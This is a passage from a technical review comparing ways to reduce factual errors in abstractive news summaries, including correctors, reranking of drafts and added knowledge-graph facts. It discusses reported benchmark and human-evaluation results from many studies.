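| Pruning by hand | 73 | 48 |
| Both by hand | 82 | 60 |
| SpanFact, rebuilt by the researchers | 6 | 0 |
| BART corrector trained on entity swaps | 7 | 1 |
| FactEdit | 8 | 1 |
| CompEdit | 13 | 1 |
| Automatic pruning | 19 | 3 |
| CompEdit, then automatic pruning | 28 | 6 |

People could fully repair 60 of the summaries with these two edits, while the best automatic combination repaired 6. The main obstacle for these correctors is therefore finding the error and choosing the right change. People could not fully repair the other 40 summaries with these edits. Many had several errors, and some had almost nothing to do with the article. The original SpanFact repaired 29% of the wrong sentences in its own test, but those sentences came from CNN/DailyMail, where a wrong sentence more often has a single mistake.

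Replacing a wrong entity works when the right one is in the source and the rest of the sentence is correct, as with "12 killed" in the Ruzhou draft. It can't fix "shooting", which isn't an entity, or a price that isn't in the article.

CompEdit can remove that price but would leave "12 killed" unchanged, because the number 12 occurs in the source. Pruning could remove "shooting" by cutting the whole phrase "in central china school shooting", but this would also remove the location. It could also delete a "not" that doesn't belong. But deletion cannot supply the correct number of dead or add a missing "not".

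Only regeneration could make all of these changes. It could also rewrite the sentence about the boys from Delaware to say that they were in a hospital after their trip. The correctors tested here rarely make such repairs, because they were trained mainly on summaries with one wrong word or phrase. Large language models can attempt them from a written instruction, without training on artificial errors.

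## Experiments that choose among several drafts

A reranker outputs the draft that scores highest for consistency with the source, without changing its wording. The drafts usually come from the summariser's beam search, but they can also come from sampling, where the summariser picks each token at random according to its probability, so repeated runs give different summaries.

The table shows three possible drafts for the Ruzhou item, with invented probabilities and scores.

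| Draft | Probability | Entailment score |
|---|---|---|
| 12 killed, 4 injured in central china | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 8 killed, 4 injured in central china | 0.32 | 0.85 |
| 4 killed, 8 injured in central china | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The summariser alone would output the first draft, while the reranker outputs the second, which is correct. If the second draft were missing, the reranker would output "12 killed", because it can't write a better summary. It would also do so if the classifier mistakenly scored the "12 killed" draft 0.90.

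### Ranking by entailment

Falke, Ribeiro and colleagues (2019), in *Ranking Generated Summaries by Correctness*, were the first to rerank summaries with entailment classifiers. They found the highest entailment probability that any source sentence gave each sentence of a draft, then averaged these values to score the draft.

The drafts came from a summariser that selects sentences from CNN/DailyMail articles and rewrites them. Crowd workers labelled five drafts for each of 200 articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect drafts, so the choice mattered. The researchers tested five classifiers on these articles and on 373 pairs of summary sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect sentence.

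| Ranked by | Pairs with the wrong sentence first | Articles with a wrong summary first |
|---|---|---|
| Summariser's own order | – | 42.1% |
| Chance | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Decomposable attention | 42.6% | 51.4% |
| InferSent | 41.3% | 38.3% |
| Shortcut-stacked encoders | 37.3% | 45.8% |
| BERT | 35.9% | 28.0% |
| ESIM | 32.4% | 39.3% |
| People | 16.1% | – |

ESIM was the best classifier on sentence pairs, but it barely improved the choice of summaries. It replaced a wrong summary with a correct one for 23 articles and did the reverse for 20. BERT improved the choice for 25 articles and worsened it for 10.

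Falke and colleagues then used ESIM to choose among 100 drafts for each of 100 new articles. The share of wrong summaries rose from 26% to 29%, because ESIM's choices replaced 11 wrong summaries with correct ones but 14 correct summaries with wrong ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the test gives no sign of a benefit. The researchers did not have the BERT classifier in time for this test.

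ESIM repaired 42% of the wrong summaries and spoiled 19% of the right ones. At these rates, reranking spoils more summaries than it repairs unless at least 31% are wrong to begin with. The comparable figures for SpanFact and the BART corrector were 2.3% and 6%. A reranker may spoil more summaries because it replaces the whole text, which can introduce errors unrelated to the one it removes.

One article reported that a house built for the former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection the day after his death. All five classifiers gave an entailment probability of at least 96% to the incorrect sentence "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". Only BERT gave the correct alternative a higher probability. Falke and colleagues suggest that the classifiers rely too much on shared words and that their training data differ too much from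 news.

*Looking Beyond Sentence-Level Natural Language Inference for Downstream Tasks* (2020) reports that a classifier trained on short texts ranked sentence pairs reasonably well but failed to rank whole summaries. Results improved as the source texts in the training data became longer.

Better entailment accuracy doesn't guarantee better reranking. In *Evaluating Factuality in Generation with Dependency-level Entailment* (2020), an ordinary classifier improved steadily at entailment during training while its reranking accuracy fluctuated widely. DAE, which checks individual grammatical links, gave more stable results. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports that a question-answering score also did better than BERT, ESIM and FactCC on the 373 sentence pairs.

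### Checking quantities

*Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Zhao, Cohen and Webber, 2020) describes HERMAN, a system that checks only quantities, which include dates, times, percentages, sums of money and other numbers. HERMAN labels each quantity in a draft as verified or unverified and gives the whole draft a score from 0 to 1. The most successful version uses the whole-draft score to rerank the drafts in the beam.

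The researchers trained HERMAN on XSum. They treated the reference summaries as verified and created unverified versions by replacing quantities with others of the same type from the article. HERMAN classified about 80% of such summaries correctly.

These labels are seriously flawed, so HERMAN learned to accept some numbers that it should reject. About 55% of XSum's summaries mention a quantity, but fewer than 16% of the test references contain one that also appears in the article. Some of the other quantities may be written differently in the article or follow from it, but many are probably unsupported.

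On BART's drafts, reranking with HERMAN raised ROUGE-1 from 44.57 to 44.79. Choosing the shortest draft gave a higher score, 45.40, but reduced the average number of quantities per summary from 0.89 to 0.69. The summaries HERMAN chose averaged 0.92, so its ROUGE-1 gain didn't come from leaving numbers out.

Three volunteers compared 37 pairs of original and reranked summaries that differed mainly in one quantity. All three agreed on which summary was more faithful in 19 cases, choosing the reranked one in 12 and the original in 7. Nineteen coin tosses would split at least this unevenly about 36% of the time. The volunteers saw the reference summary as well as the article, so they may have accepted numbers that the article doesn't support.

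In one success, the original summary reported more than 1,500 cuts to savings rates in a year. The article gave the number as 1,440, and HERMAN chose a draft that said "more than 1,000". In one failure, it replaced a correct summary about the death of a three-year-old girl with one that gave her age as six.

In 21 of the trials, at least two volunteers judged the two summaries equally unfaithful. In one, the article reported that a bookmaker's shares had fallen more than 5%, but the summaries gave 6% and 7%. Another draft in the beam may have had the right figure, but the volunteers saw only two drafts.

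### Making candidates by swapping entities

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, create new candidates from a single draft. A program looks for names and quantities in the draft that don't occur in the source and replaces them with source entities of the same type, so a date can replace only a date. A trained model then scores the variants and the original draft, and the system keeps the highest-scoring text.

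This method combines rewriting and reranking. It edits the draft to make candidate summaries, so it can produce a summary that the summariser never wrote. It then scores each complete candidate and chooses one. Because the candidates differ by only a few words, the choice is less likely to introduce errors elsewhere in the summary.

The researchers trained the scorer on XSum references whose entities all occur in the article, paired with versions containing swapped entities. Part of the training loss depends on the gap between the score of the true summary, y₊, and that of the false one, y₋:

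ranking loss = max(0, y₋ − y₊ + γ)

The margin γ is the smallest gap between the true and false summaries' scores that gives no loss. If γ is 0.2 and the scores are 0.7 for the true summary and 0.6 for the false one, the loss is 0.1, so training continues to push the scores apart.

The system changed 13.3% of BART's summaries on XSum. Two experts assessed 95 of the changed summaries.

| Judgement | Before | After |
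|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 23.8% | 59.5% |
| Extrinsic error | 71.7% | 9.2% |
| Intrinsic error | 1.7% | 29.1% |

Among the summaries the system changed, the share that were faithful rose by 36 points. The system changed only 13.3% of all summaries, so this amounts to about 5 more faithful summaries per 100. Many of the remaining errors were of a new kind, in which the system had replaced an unsupported entity with one from the source but put it in the wrong role.

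In a successful case, the draft dated Ban Ki-moon's re-election as UN secretary-general to 2007, and the system inserted the correct date, 21 June 2011. In an unsuccessful case, the draft correctly gave Helmut Kohl's age at death as 87, but the article didn't mention his age, so the system replaced it with another number from the text, 39. The original draft was among the candidates, but the scorer ranked it below the altered version.

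Like CompEdit, the method would probably leave "12 killed" in the Ruzhou draft unchanged.

### Energy scores

An energy function gives a whole summary a single score. Unlike probabilities, the scores for all possible summaries don't have to add up to 1. In *Improving Consistency for Text Summarization with Energy Functions*, Zeng, Yin and colleagues use such scores in EnergySum to train a BART summariser and to rerank its drafts.

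EnergySum adds up three weighted scores. The faithfulness score measures the overlap between a summary and the human-written reference. The factuality score comes from a classifier that compares the outputs of the original BART and the version trained for summarisation. The third score measures whether the summary contradicts itself. References exist only for the training articles, so the faithfulness score as defined can't help choose among drafts of a new article.

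On XSum, EnergySum raised a question-answering score called FEQA from 29.13 to 30.26, while ROUGE-1 fell from 43.64 to 41.69. On CNN/DailyMail, FEQA rose from 18.06 to 41.92, and ROUGE-1 fell only from 43.86 to 43.38. The human-written CNN/DailyMail summaries had a FEQA score of 30.94. EnergySum's higher score may reflect more copying, which makes the answers easier to match, rather than greater faithfulness.

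Zeng and colleagues don't report human ratings. They also don't report the effect of reranking without the new training, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the gain came from choosing better drafts.

### Agreement among drafts

*Toward Factual Summarization through Consensus and Consistency*, a Japanese study from March 2026 by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues, adds a second source of evidence, how well a draft agrees with other summaries of the same article. Its method, ConSUM, assumes that a detail found in only one draft is more likely to be wrong.

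The summariser writes 16 drafts and, in the main version, another 64 summaries for comparison. MENLI, an entailment-based score, measures how well each draft agrees with the 64 summaries. FENICE or FIZZ, which both break a draft into small claims, checks it against the article. ConSUM combines the two results:

final score = 0.75 × Z(agreement) + 0.25 × Z(consistency)

Z puts the scores on a common scale by subtracting the average over the drafts and dividing by the standard deviation.

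The researchers illustrate the idea with four drafts about a Blue Origin rocket that carried six tourists to the edge of space. One draft credits "Jeff Bezos' firm", although the source doesn't mention Bezos. It has the highest consistency score, 0.99, but the lowest agreement, 0.57. Another draft, "Rocket carried 6 tourists to space", scores 0.98 for consistency and 0.82 for agreement. Under the formula above, the Bezos draft's final score is about −0.96 and the other's is about 0.65, so the latter is selected.

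The table gives results on CNN/DailyMail for ConSUM with FENICE. The last column shows the average when the best draft for each article is chosen separately for each score.

| Summariser | Score | Usual output | ConSUM | Best draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | ROUGE-1 | 42.28 | 43.09 | 52.91 |
| BART | MENLI, against the reference | 9.80 | 13.64 | 37.09 |
| BART | FIZZ, against the article | 66.36 | 61.91 | 89.75 |
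| Llama-3 | ROUGE-1 | 34.83 | 35.31 | 40.88 |
| Llama-3 | MENLI, against the reference | 21.70 | 31.14 | 49.41 |
| Llama-3 | FIZZ, against the article | 24.98 | 28.50 | 55.71 |

The MENLI gains are partly circular because MENLI was also used to score how well each draft agreed with the others. FIZZ is a more independent check. FIZZ scores rose for Llama-3 but fell for BART, so agreement with other drafts did not always mean better support from the article.

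A longer paper by Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), *Enhancing Factuality through Consensus and Consistency in Summarization*, adds human ratings of BART summaries for 50 articles. Average factuality was 4.79 out of 5 for the usual output, 4.87 for ConSUM with FENICE and 4.74 for agreement alone. The differences are very small, and the paper reports no significance test for them.

Agreement among drafts can also reinforce an error when a summariser makes the same mistake repeatedly. If most of the drafts for the Ruzhou item said "12 killed", the correct draft would look like the outlier.

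### When no draft is correct

More drafts give a reranker more chances to find a correct one. If each draft had an independent 30% chance of being correct, five drafts would include at least one correct summary 83% of the time. But drafts from the same beam often differ by only a few words and share the same errors. Diverse beam search reduces this problem by penalising repetition across drafts. Zeng and colleagues used it for EnergySum, although they note that diverse beam search generally produces worse summaries than ordinary beam search.

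In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*, Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that as they increased the beam size, the best faithfulness score among the drafts rose clearly, while the score of the most probable draft barely changed. Larger beams therefore seem to contain better summaries that the summariser doesn't rank first, though some of the rise in the best score may come from scoring errors.

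They also tried to reach summaries outside the beam. Their lookahead method completes the summary for each promising next word, scores the completed versions for faithfulness and uses the scores to choose the word. On 200 XSum articles, crowd workers found no errors in 43.5% of the ordinary beam-search summaries, 49.5% of those chosen by reranking ten drafts and 56.5% of those written with lookahead. On CNN/DailyMail, where 98% of the beam-search summaries were already free of errors, both methods reached 98.5%.

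A system can also combine good sentences from different drafts. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) uses factuality scores to select individual sentences within a length limit. This could help when each draft has an error in a different sentence, but not when all of them contain the same wrong name.

### Choosing the scorer's mistakes

The highest-scoring draft may be the most faithful one, or the one whose faithfulness the scorer overestimates most. Adding drafts makes both more likely, and generating and scoring them takes more computation.

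Wan and colleagues found that reranking drafts by a single score often lowered the other scores, so they combined four scores, weighted to match human judgements. On XSum, this raised the FactCC score from 22.97 to 40.11, but the share of summaries that people found free of errors rose by only 6 percentage points. FactCC was one of the four scores used to choose the drafts, so its gain overstates the improvement.

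Pernes, Mendes and Martins (2022) provide the clearest evidence in *Improving abstractive summarization with energy-based re-ranking*. They trained a reranker to rank drafts as an automatic score for consistency and relevance would, and used it to choose among eight BART drafts. Two linguists compared the reranker's choices with ordinary BART summaries and with summaries from CLIFF, a summariser trained to distinguish correct summaries from damaged ones.

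On 30 XSum articles, the linguists judged the reranked summary more consistent than BART's in 15% of comparisons and less consistent in 13%. They judged it more consistent than CLIFF's in 10% and less consistent in 27%. Yet the reranked summary had a higher automatic consistency score than CLIFF's for 22 of the 30 articles. In three cases where both linguists preferred CLIFF's summary, the reranked one contained obviously unsupported statements, and in two of these it still had the higher automatic score.

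Ladhak and colleagues found that faithfulness scores are biased towards copied text, and *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes the same bias. It can also affect reranking. Wan and colleagues found that their more faithful methods copied more, although the gain in faithfulness was much larger than the loss of original wording.

Language models used as scorers can also give scores that are too high. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) had GPT-4.1 write several drafts and a language-model judge choose one. Without examples in the prompt, this made the summaries more similar to the references, but GPT-5 with a simple prompt had the best automatic faithfulness scores.

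In a separate evaluation of five systems, an automatic GPT-based judge gave average faithfulness ratings between 4.96 and 4.99 out of 5, while human ratings ranged from 3.98 to 4.42. The judge rated a method that first extracts sentences slightly above GPT-5, although people rated GPT-5 much higher. If a judge gives nearly every draft a near-perfect score, small scoring errors can determine which draft is chosen.

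## Experiments that run both approaches on the same material

Most studies test only one of the two approaches. A few apply both to the same collection of articles, but these rarely start from the same drafts.

### A graph and a corrector from one team

Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020) built both FASum, the summariser with a knowledge graph, and FC, the corrector that learned to undo artificial entity swaps. They describe the two together in *Boosting Factual Correctness of Abstractive Summarization with Knowledge Graph*, an early version of the FASum paper. FC can edit drafts from any summariser, so they also ran it on FASum's output.

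The table gives the FactCC scores on CNN/DailyMail from the published version of the paper. Bottom-Up selects likely phrases from the article and then writes with them, while UniLM is a pretrained model fine-tuned on summaries.

| Drafts from | Before FC | After FC | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom-Up | 83.9 | 85.3 | +1.4 |
| UniLM | 87.2 | 87.0 | −0.2 |
| FASum | 87.8 | 88.1 | +0.3 |

The weakest drafts gained the most, and the two stronger sets, which left FC fewer errors to repair, barely changed.

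The last row also shows that the two methods can be used together. The graph produced nearly all of the combined gain, raising the summariser's score from 85.0 to 87.8, and FC then added 0.3. Because the classifier is imperfect, that 0.3 may not reflect a real improvement.

On XSum, FC raised Bottom-Up's score by about 1 point (a relative gain of 1.2%) and the score of TConvS2S, a summariser guided by the article's topics, by about 3 points (3.9%). TConvS2S had the higher score to begin with, so the quality of the drafts doesn't fully determine how much a corrector helps. The kinds of error the drafts contain probably matter too.

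Human judges compared summaries before and after correction. For Bottom-Up, they found the corrected version more accurate in 42.3% of comparisons and less accurate in 15.0%. For UniLM, the better summariser, the figures were 31.2% and 20.4%. The margin in favour of FC was therefore 27 points for Bottom-Up and 11 for UniLM, so judges still favoured the corrected UniLM summaries even though their FactCC score fell slightly.

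These margins probably apply only to summaries that FC changed. FC altered 48.3% of the Bottom-Up drafts, but the judges saw a difference in 57.3% of their comparisons, which would hardly be possible if they had judged a random sample of all drafts. Across all Bottom-Up drafts, the margin would be closer to 13 points.

In a Bottom-Up draft about Israel's Memorial Day, FC changed Valerie to Philippe Braham, as the BART corrector did. It also moved the commemoration from France to Israel and changed "Israel's Prime Minister" to "France's". The draft also garbled a statement that the French authorities had foiled a terror plot into a claim that the plot "has not been done". FC left that phrase unchanged because replacing a name could not fix it.

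This study tests FASum and FC on the same articles and scores both with ROUGE and the same version of FactCC. But FactCC may favour FC, since both were trained on swapped entities and back-translated paraphrases. The human evaluations are harder to compare, because judges rated FASum's summaries on a scale from 1 to 3 but compared FC's edits side by side with the originals.

A direct comparison would start with FASum without its graph, then either add the graph or pass the draft summaries through FC. In the closest available results, adding the graph raised FASum's score by 2.8 points from 85.0, and FC raised Bottom-Up's by 1.4 points from 83.9. The graph produced the larger gain, but the two sets of drafts may have contained different mistakes.

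### The same outside facts before and after drafting

Dong, Wieting and Verga (2022), in *Faithful to the Document or to the World*, supplied facts from the public knowledge graph Wikidata at both stages. Yue Dong also led the work on SpanFact, but this study aims to make summaries factual even when the article lacks the necessary detail, as with more than half of the places named in XSum's reference summaries.

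One article reports a fire at a company called Plasgran in Wimblington. The draft summary placed the fire at a recycling centre in Oxfordshire. Wikidata links Wimblington to Cambridgeshire and Plasgran to plastic recycling, and the corrected summary has "a plastic recycling centre in Cambridgeshire". A strict test of faithfulness would still count the county as an addition, because the article doesn't name it.

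For the fact-input method, a program linked the entities in an article to their Wikidata entries and collected every fact with one of those entities as its subject. It wrote each fact as a string, such as "Simon Coveney country of citizen Ireland", and appended the strings to the article. The researchers then fine-tuned a T5 model with 3 billion parameters on the longer inputs.

There were too many facts to fit in the input. An article had an average of 1,837 facts across all entity types, so the researchers kept only those about places. That still left 790 facts per article on XSum, averaging 7.8 tokens each, or about 6,200 tokens in total. The input limit was 1,024 tokens, including the article. If an average XSum article takes up 550 tokens, only about 60 facts fit after it, and the system cuts off the rest.

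Two control experiments tested whether the content of the facts mattered. One appended random words and the other random facts.

| Input | FactCC | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Article only | 23.71 | 43.67 |
| Article and random words | 23.72 | 44.40 |
| Article and random facts | 24.11 | 44.59 |
| Article and linked facts about places | 24.15 | 44.83 |

The linked facts raised FactCC by 0.44 points, but random facts raised it by 0.40, so only 0.04 points of the gain came from choosing facts related to the article. Adding random words produced most of the gain in ROUGE. Without these controls, the results would have looked like modest support for adding facts.

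Relevant facts could still help despite this result. The input limit may have removed the few facts a summary needed, and any that remained were mixed with dozens of others.

The post-edit method avoided the limit by storing the facts outside the input. T5 first wrote a draft from the article alone. A program then blanked out the draft's entities, and the Fact Injected Language Model (FILM) filled the gaps using the article, the blanked-out draft and a memory that can hold millions of facts.

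FILM stores each fact as a key, formed from the subject and relation, and a value, which is the object. For each blank, FILM compares the vector at that position with the keys, retrieves the values of the best matches and uses them to predict an entity. In the fire story, the blank after "recycling centre in" should match the key (Wimblington, historic county), which has the value Cambridgeshire. SpanFact could not make this correction because it can only choose phrases from the article.

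The researchers measured success by linking the entities in the summary and the reference to Wikidata entries and checking whether the entries matched, so "USA" and "America" would count as the same entity. They split the XSum results by whether the article contains the correct entity.

| Entity type | In the article? | T5 draft | After FILM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | No | 68.72 | 73.40 |
| Place | Yes | 64.29 | 65.32 |
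| Person | No | 79.95 | 76.07 |
| Person | Yes | 79.80 | 72.63 |
| Organisation | No | 66.80 | 50.08 |
| Organisation | Yes | 73.96 | 55.50 |

FILM improved results for places but worsened them for people and organisations, and the losses for organisations were several times as large as the gains for places. Wikidata covers places better than people or organisations. A town's county is also a stable fact, while a person or company may have many links, most of them irrelevant to the story. These results support using FILM only for places.

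A second T5 model that filled the same blanks without a fact memory left the place scores almost unchanged, at 68.73 and 64.33. Blanking out entities and predicting them again therefore doesn't by itself explain the improvement. On a subset of CNN/DailyMail where every reference summary names a place missing from the article, FILM's gain for such places was much smaller, from 29.58 to 30.31.

To separate FILM's own mistakes from those in the drafts, the researchers also tested the models on filling in entities blanked out of the reference summaries. On XSum, FILM restored 77.5% of the entities in summaries that needed outside knowledge, compared with 73.1% for the T5 model without a fact memory. When the article contained all the entities, FILM restored 67.2% and T5 restored 71.2%. FILM seems to use outside facts even when the answer is in the text. Some of these errors may be harmless, since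 replacing "Manhattan" with "New York City" counts as an error even if both are true.

Three annotators compared entities before and after FILM's revision and gave 288 judgements in total. They preferred the revised entity in 26.7% of cases and the original in 22.3%, and found neither factual in 31.3%. The researchers describe the difference as statistically significant, but the human evidence for FILM is weak. The percentages correspond to about 77 preferences against 64, and 141 fair coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about 31% of the time.

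The FactCC score fell from 22.84 to 21.32 after FILM revised the summaries. Some drop is expected because FactCC checks a summary against the article and can penalise true details from elsewhere. But the T5 model without a fact memory produced the same drop, so outside facts can't fully explain it.

Both experiments in the study use the same collection and type of summariser, but their baselines differ. T5 without added facts has a FactCC score of 23.71 and a ROUGE-1 score of 43.67 in the input experiment, compared with 22.84 and 45.14 in the revision experiment. Dong, Wieting and Verga measured entity matching only for the revised drafts. Their results suggest that outside facts can help to correct wrong places, but don't show whether the facts work better before or after drafting.

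### Filtering, correction and reranking under seven scores

Chaudhury, Swaminathan and colleagues (2022), in *X-FACTOR*, compared the approaches more evenly. They applied data filtering, a corrector and reranking to PEGASUS, a pretrained encoder-decoder model, and evaluated each method with seven consistency scores. Most of the tests used XSum articles from FactCollect, a collection of summaries with human labels.

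Filtering used a consistency score to select article-summary pairs for training. With an entailment score and a strict threshold, it kept only about 6,000 to 7,000 of XSum's roughly 204,000 training pairs.

For reranking, PEGASUS wrote several summaries at different temperatures, a setting that controls how readily it picks less probable words.

To train the corrector, the researchers had the summariser, PEGASUS, generate ten summaries of each training article. They used the lowest-scoring summary as the draft and the highest-scoring one as the correction, if the two scores differed enough. These pairs contain real errors instead of artificial entity swaps. But the two summaries may also cover different parts of the article, so the corrector may learn to replace a draft instead of repairing it.

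Filtering is a training-side method because it produces a different summariser, but it isn't strictly a fact-input method because it only removes training examples. The summariser receives no extracted facts or graph, and the consistency score does not enter its loss. A good result for filtering is evidence that cleaner training data helps, but it can't show that giving the summariser facts would help.

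The researchers built versions of each method for different scores. The table compares the three versions that used SummaC, an entailment score.

| Score | PEGASUS | Filtering | Corrector | Reranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC, used by all three methods | 22.9 | 27.3 | 23.8 | 24.1 |
| FactCC | 32.6 | 38.8 | 34.5 | 33.4 |
| FactGraph | 19.3 | 30.6 | 25.1 | 21.1 |
| CTC | 78.6 | 81.6 | 79.3 | 78.4 |
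| BARTScore | 6.3 | 9.0 | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| ANLI | 75.9 | 69.7 | 71.3 | 77.6 |
| Q² | 7.1 | – | 5.5 | 6.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 44.1 | 38.1 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

FactGraph compares the wording of the two texts and graphs of their meaning. CTC measures how well their content aligns, and BARTScore uses the probabilities that BART assigns to a text. ANLI is another entailment score, and Q² is based on question answering.

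Filtering brought the largest gains on FactCC, FactGraph, CTC and BARTScore, but it lowered ROUGE-1 by 6 points and ANLI by about the same amount. The corrector brought smaller gains and barely lowered ROUGE, but it also lowered ANLI. Reranking changed little except the score it used for ranking.

The researchers checked the scores against the human labels in FactCollect to decide which to trust. They used AUROC, the probability that a correct summary scores higher than an incorrect one, where 0.5 is chance. FactGraph reached 0.95, SummaC and CTC 0.92, FactCC 0.84, Q² 0.83 and ANLI 0.81. This gives some reason to trust the gains on FactGraph and CTC over the losses on ANLI, although FactGraph had an advantage because its training data came from the same collection. ROUGE-1 scored 0.38, so it usually ranked the incorrect summary higher.

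Chaudhury and colleagues disregard the score that a method optimised when they compare results. For example, reranking drafts by FactCC was bound to raise the FactCC score, because the system used that score to choose the drafts. On XSum, it rose from 32.6 to 45.1, while four other scores each changed by less than a point. SummaC rose from 22.9 to 23.0, FactGraph from 19.3 to 20.0 and ANLI from 75.9 to 76.0, and CTC fell by 0.1.

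A gain on the optimised score can reflect a real improvement. Reranking CNN/DailyMail summaries by FactCC raised their FactCC score from 42.5 to 65.1, but it also raised SummaC from 38.2 to 42.4 and FactGraph from 78.0 to 80.5. The summaries probably improved, though by much less than the FactCC gain suggests.

One XSum article reports that UN officials fear genocide and ethnic cleansing in South Sudan. PEGASUS added that the civil war could be the world's worst since the Second World War, which isn't in the article. A summariser trained on data filtered by ANLI wrote only that the war "is spiralling out of control", which avoids the error by saying very little. Reranking with FactCC selected a summary in which the war "has been described as" genocide and ethnic cleansing. The researchers count this as supported, but it arguably presents the officials' warning as a description of the war.

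Combining the methods scored higher on FactGraph than using either alone. The summariser trained on data filtered by FactCC scored 24.0, the SummaC corrector applied to ordinary PEGASUS drafts scored 25.1, and the same corrector applied to the first summariser's drafts scored 28.8. Neither component used FactGraph, so this gain is not circular. It is clearer than the 0.3 points that FC added to FASum, although the evidence is again a single automatic score.

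All three methods in this study start from the same pretrained model and are evaluated on the same tests, so they are more comparable than the two approaches in either of the other studies. But the filtered summariser was trained on far fewer examples, so its results reflect both cleaner data and less data. The comparison also uses only automatic scores, with no human ratings of the new summaries.

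### FASum against corrected drafts

The study also rescored summaries from earlier systems, including FASum and drafts corrected by FC. This gives a second comparison between a graph and a corrector, on the XSum part of FactCollect.

| Score | UniLM with FC | TConvS2S with FC | FASum |
|---|---|---|---|
| FactCC | 27.6 | 31.9 | 35.1 |
| FactGraph | 12.1 | 5.4 | 3.9 |
| CTC | 77.5 | – | 73.4 |
| SummaC | 21.6 | 21.2 | 21.0 |
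| BARTScore | 4.1 | 3.5 | 3.4 |
| ANLI | 54.7 | 33.2 | 20.8 |
| Q² | 4.9 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| ROUGE-1 | 41.9 | 31.7 | 30.8 |

FASum beats the corrected UniLM drafts on FactCC but scores lower on the other six consistency metrics. This is not a fair test of the graph, because UniLM is pretrained and FASum isn't. TConvS2S is a better match, since it isn't pretrained either and its ROUGE score is similar to FASum's. Its corrected drafts score much higher than FASum's summaries on ANLI and slightly higher on three other metrics, tie on Q², and score lower on FactCC.

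Zhu and colleagues used FactCC as their main automatic measure of factual accuracy, so their ranking might have differed with another score. FASum still received better human ratings on CNN/DailyMail. Ordinary PEGASUS, with no graph or corrector, beats all three systems in the table on every score except FactCC, where FASum leads. Using a stronger summariser appears to matter more than choosing between these two methods.

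In *CLIFF*, Cao and Wang (2021) compared their own training method with a graph-based method, a corrector and reranking on CNN/DailyMail. The corrector was the BART model that Cao, Dong and colleagues trained on entity swaps. The main metric was QuestEval, which scores a summary using questions about both the summary and the article.

| System | QuestEval | FactCC | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 50.94 | 49.07 | 40.82 |
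| BART with corrector | 50.93 | 49.06 | 40.82 |
| BART reranked by FactCC | 51.02 | 49.84 | 40.89 |
| FASum | 50.73 | 50.58 | 37.18 |
| BART trained with CLIFF | 51.05 | 50.05 | 41.01 |

The five QuestEval scores are within about 0.3 points of each other. In this collection, QuestEval correlates at only −0.33 with the share of a summary's words that human annotators marked as wrong, so such small differences can't establish a ranking. FASum again has the highest FactCC score and the lowest score on another measure, but it starts from a weaker model than the others.

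The corrector hardly affected BART's drafts, but it made those from PEGASUS worse, lowering FactCC from 44.44 to 32.96 and QuestEval from 50.21 to 49.48. Correctors can edit drafts from any summariser, but they do not necessarily improve them.

CLIFF itself uses contrastive learning, which trains the summariser to give correct summaries similar vectors and wrong ones different vectors. For two correct summaries with vectors h_i and h_j, the loss is:

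loss = −log [exp(sim(h_i, h_j)) / Σ_k exp(sim(h_i, h_k))]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, and the sum covers the other correct and wrong summaries of the same article. Suppose an article has two correct summaries, with a similarity of 0.9, and one wrong summary. If the wrong summary has a similarity of 0.5 to the first correct one, the loss is 0.51. If training reduces that similarity to −0.5, the loss falls to 0.22.

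The best version on XSum takes its wrong examples from the summariser's own drafts, choosing those in which the model gave a low probability to the first token of a name or number. In one summary of a football match, BART gave "Manchester City", which was wrong, a probability of 0.10, and "Wayne", a correct first name that the article didn't contain, a probability of 0.92. Low probability can therefore help to separate invented entities from correct ones that the article doesn't contain.

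Three judges compared 100 summaries from each collection with ordinary BART summaries. On XSum, they rated CLIFF's summaries more factual in 31.3% of comparisons and less factual in 7.0%. For reranking, the figures were 23.7% and 4.7%. On CNN/DailyMail, they rated CLIFF's summaries more factual in 20.0% of comparisons and less factual in 2.3%, compared with 4.7% and 0.7% for reranking. The judges also noted that CLIFF replaced wrong names and numbers with correct ones more often than reranking did.

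Cao and Wang say that reranking can favour odd wording with a high FactCC score without making summaries more factual, and QuestEval scores did fall slightly on XSum. But their human judges preferred the reranked summaries on factual grounds about five times as often as the originals, so the automatic scores may have missed a real improvement. The judges did not assess FASum or the corrector, so there are no human ratings comparing a graph with post-editing.

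### The disputed loss of ROUGE

In the SpanFact paper, Dong and colleagues argue for correctors partly because they reduce ROUGE scores less. They write that summarisers with complex components for controlling facts "often have drops of 5-10 ROUGE points", citing Zhu and colleagues without giving figures. SpanFact lowered ROUGE-1 by 0.1 to 0.2 points on CNN/DailyMail and by up to 1.6 on XSum, depending on the version of SpanFact and the draft summaries it corrected.

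The size of FASum's loss depends on the baseline. The FASum paper was published at a conference in 2021, after the SpanFact paper, so Dong and colleagues probably used a preprint, though it is not certain which one. The next table compares the published version with the early version, *Boosting Factual Correctness*. SpanFact's figures are for its one-at-a-time version on drafts from BertSumAbs.

| Comparison | ROUGE-1, CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1, XSum |
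|---|---|---|
| FASum against UniLM, early version | −4.5 | −10.4 |
| FASum against UniLM, published version | −2.8 | −11.9 |
| FASum against itself without the graph, early version | +0.5 | −0.6 |
| FASum against itself without the graph, published version | −0.5 | −1.2 |
| SpanFact against the unedited draft | −0.1 | −1.3 |

The gaps between the early FASum and UniLM, 4.5 and 10.4 points, are close to the quoted range and may be its source. But they mainly reflect that UniLM was pretrained and the early FASum was not. There is a gap even when FASum has no graph. That version scored 38.35 on CNN/DailyMail, where UniLM scored 43.33, and 29.23 on XSum, where UniLM scored 39.04.

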